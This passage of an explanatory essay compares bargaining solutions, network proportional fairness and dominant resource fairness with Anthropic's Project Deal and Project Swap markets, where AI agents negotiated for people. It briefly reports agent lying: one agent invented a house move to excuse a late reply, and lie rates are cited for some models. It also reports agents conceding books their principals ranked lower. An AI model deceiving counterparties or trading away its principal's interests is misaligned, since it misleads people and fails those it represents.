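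With the corrections, neither party ever got less than its disagreement payoff. Without them, at least one party did in 6% of the artificial problems. This result is strong evidence that the corrections work when the researchers know the shape of the frontier.

The results on human data are harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues measure distance from the frontier using a circular arc of radius 1. In both human datasets, the corrected system's reported product and percentage imply that the Nash solution has a product of 0.5, the largest possible on such an arc when both disagreement payoffs are zero. But the true frontier depends on what the two people want. If both want exactly the same items, it is a straight line, and the largest product is only 0.25. The scores therefore seem to measure how close the system came to the Nash solution of an assumed problem. Some of the utility pairs it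 generated may not correspond to any possible division of the items.

The system doesn't negotiate or assign items, so someone would still have to find a division that produces the chosen utilities. It also needs honest inputs, which language models may not supply. *PieArena* measured lie rates of about 11% for Grok 4 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. If a designer knows the possible divisions and both parties' utilities, ordinary software can compute the Nash solution exactly. The diffusion method would be most useful when the possible divisions are unknown, but the tests on human data don't establish that it finds the Nash solution in that case.

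## Division rules and agent markets in use

Some computer systems already divide resources with formulas that match bargaining solutions. Mobile networks use them many times a second to select whose data to send next, and data centres use them to select whose job gets the next free processor. The users don't negotiate, because an engineer has already chosen the rule. By contrast, Anthropic has run two markets for its own employees in which language models negotiated over real goods and no formula determined the result.

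### Proportional fairness in networks

In 1998, Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan published a theory of how a network could share its capacity among the people who send data through it. They used a standard called proportional fairness. A division is proportionally fair if no other feasible division has a positive total when we add up the users' percentage changes. For two users with data rates x₁ and x₂, every other feasible pair (y₁, y₂) must satisfy

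(y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + (y₂ − x₂)/x₂ ≤ 0.

Suppose a mobile-phone mast can send data to only one phone at a time. A's phone is nearby and receives 100 megabits a second while the mast serves it. B's is far away and receives 20. If each phone gets half the time, their average rates are 50 and 10. To give both the same rate, the mast must spend five-sixths of its time on B, and each gets 16.7. Moving from equal rates to equal time raises A's rate by 200% and lowers B's by 40%, a total of +160%, so equal rates fail the test. Moving from equal time to equal rates lowers A's rate by 67% and raises B's by 67%. These changes sum to zero, as do the changes from equal time to any other split that uses all the mast's time, so equal time passes.

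If each user's utility is its data rate, the proportionally fair division is the Nash solution with a disagreement point of (0, 0). The Nash solution maximizes the product x₁x₂, so it also maximizes log x₁ + log x₂. A small change in a rate changes its logarithm by about the percentage change in the rate, so the percentage changes in a small move from the Nash solution can't add up to more than zero. Those in a large move can't either, because the feasible set is convex and therefore contains a small step in the same direction, which changes the two rates in the same proportions. Conversely, a proportionally fair division maximizes the product. When a rate moves from x to y, its logarithm rises by log(y/x), which is never more than (y − x)/x, so if the percentage changes add up to zero or less, the product can't rise.

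The mast's decision resembles the double-value version of the machine-time example. A receives five times as much data per second of mast time as B, but the rule divides the time equally. The utilitarian rule would give all of the time to A, which would raise the mast's total output from 60 to 100 megabits a second.

Many mobile networks use a version of this rule. In each time slot of about a millisecond, the mast serves the phone whose possible data rate at that moment is highest relative to its recent average rate. Phones therefore tend to get their turns when their signal is better than usual.

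The match between proportional fairness and the Nash solution depends on the assumptions that data rate measures utility and that a user without service gets nothing. The first is doubtful for a video call, which needs a minimum rate to work at all. The second fails in the fallback version of the machine-time example, where A has a standing offer of 20 hours elsewhere. Proportional fairness would still divide the machine 50–50, whereas the Nash solution gives A 60 hours. Equally patient agents who haggled would also settle on 50–50, but only if the offer were an outside option.

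Kelly and colleagues also described how a network could reach a fair division without asking users for their preferences. Each user chooses how much to spend per minute, and each link has a price that rises while demand exceeds capacity. A user's rate is its spending divided by the price. If a link can carry 100 units a minute, and A spends 70 cents a minute and B spends 30, the price settles at one cent per unit, and they get 70 and 30 units. This is the weighted Nash solution with a weight of 0.7 for A. Nash's axioms without symmetry do not fix the weight, but here the users set it by how much they pay.

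A large user can gain by spending less to keep the price down. Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that this behaviour wastes at most a quarter of the total value users could have got from the network.

Multiple identities are harder to deal with. Internet software has traditionally shared capacity between connections, not people, so a program that opens two connections through a crowded link gets about twice the share of a program that opens one. Kalai's result about players who stand for several identical players predicts this advantage. Bob Briscoe, a network engineer, criticised sharing by connection for this reason in 2007. The senders' computers also carry out most of the internet's congestion control, so a program that doesn't slow down when a link is full can take more than its share.

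### Dominant resource fairness

Different computing jobs need processors and memory in different proportions. In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed a rule for dividing several resources at once. It extends max-min fairness, which makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Their slides, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, illustrate max-min fairness with three users sharing one processor. Each gets a third, but if one wants only 20%, the other two get 40% each.

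When there are several resources, a user's dominant resource is the one its tasks need most of, as a fraction of the cluster's total. The user's dominant share is the fraction of that resource it has received. The rule makes dominant shares equal across users.

In the paper's main example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is one-ninth of the processors and two-ninths of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which is one-third of the processors and one-eighteenth of the memory, so B's dominant resource is processors. A scheduler can apply the rule by always starting the next task for the user with the smaller dominant share. The two users start with equal shares, and the example breaks the tie in A's favor.

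| Next task | A's dominant share | B's dominant share | Processors left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 0 | 8 | 14 GB |
| B | 2/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 13 GB |
| A | 4/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 9 GB |
| B | 4/9 | 6/9 | 1 | 8 GB |
| A | 6/9 | 6/9 | 0 | 4 GB |

A ends up with three tasks and B with two. Alone on the cluster, A could run 4.5 tasks before the memory ran out, and B could run 3 before the processors did. Each gets two-thirds of what it could have had alone, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if utility is the number of tasks and neither user can run any without a deal. The two rules agree whenever both users have unlimited work, because a user alone could add tasks until its dominant share reached 1. A user's dominant share therefore equals the number of tasks it runs divided by the maximum it could run alone.

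The next table compares the result with other ways of dividing the cluster, assuming that users can run fractions of tasks.

| Rule | A's tasks | B's tasks | Left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant resource fairness | 3 | 2 | 4 GB |
| Nash | 4.1 | 1.6 | Nothing |
| Egalitarian, counting tasks | 2.25 | 2.25 | 6.75 GB |
| Half of each resource to each user | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 processors, 7.5 GB |

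Dominant resource fairness leaves 4 GB unused, but this doesn't violate Pareto efficiency, because neither user can start another task without a processor and none are free. The Nash solution uses all the processors and memory, but A then runs 91% of its maximum number of tasks and B only 55%. If tasks can't be split, both rules give A three tasks and B two. The Nash solution picks this allocation because the product of the task counts is 6, compared with 4 for the nearest alternative, four and one.

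### Why the designers preferred their rule

Ghodsi and colleagues wanted users to have a reason to share a cluster. Under their rule, every user does at least as well as they would with a separate, equal share of every resource. In the example, A could run 2.25 tasks on half of the cluster and B could run 1.5, and both run more by sharing. This guarantee is individual rationality with the equal shares as the disagreement point. It matters when two departments pool machines they bought separately and either could take its half back.

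The Nash solution also meets this condition here, but it changes if the designer uses those equal parts as the disagreement point. With the disagreement point at (2.25, 1.5), it gives A about 3.4 tasks and B about 1.9. Much of the difference between the two rules in the table therefore comes from assuming that a user without a deal gets nothing.

The designers also wanted a rule that users couldn't manipulate by lying about what their tasks need. The Nash solution fails this test in the same example. Suppose B claims that each of its tasks needs 4 GB of memory instead of 1. The Nash solution then gives each user enough for 2.25 of its reported tasks. B receives 6.75 processors, which lets it run 2.25 real tasks instead of 1.6, and leaves most of its memory idle. A can run only 2.25 tasks instead of 4.1.

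Under dominant resource fairness, the same lie hurts B. Processors are still B's dominant resource, so the lie doesn't entitle B to a larger share of them and only makes the memory run out sooner. B gets 1.8 tasks instead of the 2 it would have had by telling the truth, and the other user gets 2.7. Ghodsi and colleagues proved that users can't gain by lying about what their tasks need, that the rule is Pareto efficient, and that no user would prefer another's bundle of resources.

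Dominant resource fairness measures each user's share against the whole machine, not against the most that the user could use. In the capped version of the machine-time example, it gives A and B 50 hours each, whether or not B reports its limit of 50 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, by contrast, gave B a reason to hide that limit. If B could use only 40 hours, dominant resource fairness would give B 40 and A 60. The rule therefore matches the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution only while both users have more work than the cluster can handle.

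The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still has other weaknesses. If the operator doubles the memory to 36 GB, A could run nine tasks alone, and the rule now gives A 4.5 tasks and B 1.5. B loses half a task because the cluster improved, which breaks strong monotonicity. The protection against lying covers only lies about tasks. If A could register as two users, it would run about 4.2 tasks instead of 3, and B would drop to 1.4. The operator has to prevent this by controlling who can open an account.

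The rule has been easy enough to put into practice. The research group that devised it built it into Mesos, a program for managing clusters, and Hadoop YARN, another cluster manager, offers it as an option. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a design note for the Kubernetes scheduler Kube-Batch, applies it to graphics processors as well as ordinary processors and memory. The scheduler calculates each job's largest share of any resource and starts the next task for the job whose largest share is smallest. This calculation is quick and simple, though the rule's availability in YARN doesn't show how many clusters use it.

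### A market run by agents

Processors and memory are easy to count, but second-hand goods are worth different amounts to different people. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude models buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled in ordinary language in a Slack channel, with no fixed protocol, and closed deals without consulting anyone. (Anthropic doesn't recommend this last arrangement outside an experiment.)

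The market ran four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest. Participants found out about the different models, and which run was real, only after completing a survey. In the real run, which was one of the two that used only Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The participants then met and exchanged the goods.

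Chance alone decided who got the stronger agent, so the two groups of participants should have done equally well on average if the model made no difference. That makes this a good test of equal treatment, although Nash's symmetry axiom doesn't directly cover the sale of a used bicycle, which looks different to the buyer and the seller.

Anthropic estimated that participants completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. One owner's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was.

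The price estimates are based only on items that sold, and agents chose which deals to pursue. If Opus found more eager buyers, some of its advantage came from searching rather than haggling, but a principal with a weaker agent would lose money either way.

Aggressive instructions helped much less than a better model. Items from sellers who had asked for a tough negotiator sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set higher asking prices. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for a tough negotiator didn't pay less. The Project Deal sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, though, and in the MIT competition, agents with dominant prompts claimed more of the gain.

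The participants mostly failed to notice the inequality. They gave deals by Opus an average rating of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 preferred the Haiku run, which could easily be chance. The survey showed participants the results of all four runs, but not which models had produced them. People in an ordinary market would see only one set of results, so the market's operator can't rely on complaints to learn that some people have worse agents.

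### Gains and losses that prices don't show

Waste occurs when goods stay with people who value them less than somebody else does. A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller, so the price differences don't show that the market wasted anything.

The number of deals is weak evidence about efficiency. Roughly a third of the listed items sold, but many of the others may have been worth more to their owners than to anyone else. Participants with Opus made more deals, so Haiku may have missed some good ones. Or Opus may have won items that a buyer with Haiku would otherwise have bought, which need not have changed the total gain. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, but this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. To measure efficiency, Anthropic would have needed to know what each item was worth to every potential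 buyer.

Individual rationality is easier to check for sellers than for buyers. The interviews recorded the lowest price each seller would accept, so researchers can compare every sale with that limit. For a buyer, an agent had to estimate an item's value from a conversation that usually didn't mention it. One agent bought a snowboard identical to one its principal already owned. The agent had judged his tastes well, but a second copy is probably worth much less to him than the first, so a price that suits someone without a snowboard could have left him worse off than no deal.

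Some principals wanted things that could not be inferred from prices. One told Claude to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Another wanted her colleagues to enjoy a free day with her dog. While discussing the dog, an agent blamed a late reply on a recent house move that it had made up. That lie was harmless, but an agent could just as easily invent a competing offer, and the other side would then misjudge that agent's fallback.

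The published bicycle negotiation also shows how far the agents were from applying a bargaining solution. The buyer's agent began by saying it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent suggested $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. That price is the midpoint between their two offers, not between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. If the seller's agent had opened at $95 and the buyer's agent had still offered $55, the midpoint would have been $75. Sellers can therefore profit by opening high, even when both agents believe they have compromised equally.

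The setting was also unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers who worked for the same company, which gave them the money their agents spent. In a market between businesses, agents would probably face more pressure and deception.

### Swapping books

In September 2026, Anthropic published Project Swap, a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books on an open trading floor. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that 201 people took part. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless. The other half also had instructions to make sure everyone got a book they liked.

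Each participant also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared that ranking with the agent's. After a five-minute chat, the average agent put 61% of pairs in the same order as the participant did. That is about 27 of the 45 pairs, and guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic nevertheless calls the result surprisingly good for so short a conversation.

Errors of this size can do a lot of damage even if the agents bargain perfectly. Suppose two people could swap books, and each agent has a 61% chance of judging correctly whether its own principal would prefer the other's book, with independent errors. If both people would gain from the swap, both agents recognise this only 37% of the time. If neither person wants to swap, both agents wrongly agree to it 15% of the time. If only one would gain, the swap goes ahead 24% of the time and leaves the other person worse off. Real agents may do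 better when a preference is strong, since people are more likely to mention a favourite author than a slight leaning.

The experiment's results fit this calculation. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants. An agent that is wrong about the preferences of the person it represents can miss gains or accept a loss even if it negotiates without mistakes.

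Because the participants ranked the books themselves, researchers can test some of the axioms against their real preferences. They can use the rankings to check whether two people would both gain from another swap, or whether someone received a book they liked less than their own, but not whether the market reached the Nash solution, because rankings don't measure how much someone prefers one book to another. Individual rationality is also easy to satisfy in this market, because people brought books they wanted to give away and almost any book would have been an improvement.

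Equal principals again got unequal results. According to Colliander, ruthless instructions improved an agent's result by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku with Opus improved it by about 0.12. Both figures are averages among Anthropic's own models in one kind of trade. Ruthless instructions might have a different effect in a market with money or several rounds of business.

Some of these agents accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would take one home, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026). Such a concession can raise the total gain, and it can satisfy individual rationality if the principal still prefers the new book to the old one. But the researchers chose the agents' cooperative instructions, and a principal who expected an agent to get the best available book might object to the concession as disloyal, even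 though a more generous principal would have made it anyway.

### Computing the swaps instead

A computer could also divide the books without haggling. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published a rule for this in 1974 and credited it to David Gale. Each person points to the owner of the book they like best, who may be themselves. If we follow the pointing from person to person, we eventually return to someone we have already passed, so there is always at least one loop. Everyone in a loop gets the book they chose and leaves. The others then point again, choosing among the remaining books.

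Suppose Dina brings a thriller, Elif a history and Farid a novel. Dina wants the history, Elif wants the novel and Farid wants the thriller. Each would rather keep their own book than take the remaining one, so no two of them would agree to swap. Their agents would have to arrange a three-way deal, or one would have to accept an unwanted book in the hope of trading it later. The rule identifies the three-way trade at once and gives all three their favourites.

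If nobody is indifferent between two books, the result is Pareto efficient, and nobody ends up with a book they like less than their own. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking. Shapley's negative result about bargaining with rankings alone does not apply to this rule, because the rule also uses who owns what, which the bargaining problem leaves out. Ownership also breaks the symmetry between the participants, since a person who brings a popular book is more likely to get a favourite in return.

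Running this rule on the agents' rankings would not have solved the main problem in Project Swap, though. The rule treats the rankings it receives as correct, so the result would be efficient only according to the agents' rankings, which matched the participants' preferences on 61% of pairs. The rule would work as intended if participants submitted their own rankings, but they would then have to read about and rank every book on offer, which is the effort the agents were meant to spare them.

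Colliander reports that the Project Swap researchers compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass licensing exams and seek the best available price for their clients. They suggest that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients. The ranking of ten books is a simple version of such a test. It takes a few minutes and could reveal an unready agent before it makes any binding deals.

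### What operators know and markets don't

A cluster operator can apply axioms directly because it has everything the formula requires. The next table compares the operator's position with that of the two agent markets.

| What a bargaining solution needs | In a cluster | In the agent markets |
|---|---|---|
| The feasible set | The operator knows how many processors and how much memory it has | It depends on what everyone owns and would accept |
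| Utilities | The operator counts tasks and can measure what they use | Agents infer them from a short interview |
| A disagreement point | The operator decides what a user gets without sharing | It depends on private alternatives, such as selling to someone else |
| Enforcement | The scheduler starts only the tasks that the rule allows | The organiser must make sure that people hand over the goods |

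Dominant resource fairness keeps the division simple by ignoring how much each task matters. It gives a hospital's urgent job and a student's practice job the same share of the cluster. Operators can give the hospital a larger weight, but somebody has to decide how large, and users will argue about that. The rule also assumes that every task needs its resources in fixed proportions, which isn't true of a job that could use extra memory to save processor time.

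Enforcement was the easiest part to reproduce in Anthropic's markets because the company organised Project Deal, promised that the real run's trades would go ahead, and settled the payments itself. Strangers don't have such an organiser by default, and Anthropic notes that no legal framework yet exists for AI models that make deals on people's behalf.

The operator of a larger market could give everyone the same model, which would remove the largest source of unequal results in both experiments. It could also confidentially collect each seller's minimum price and each buyer's maximum and set the price halfway between them, so that a bold opening offer would no longer matter. Sellers would then have a reason to overstate their minimums and buyers to understate their maximums, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that some mutually beneficial deals would still fail. The operator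 would have no record of how much a buyer really wanted a snowboard to check against the reported maximum, whereas a cluster operator can compare the memory a job requested with the memory it used.
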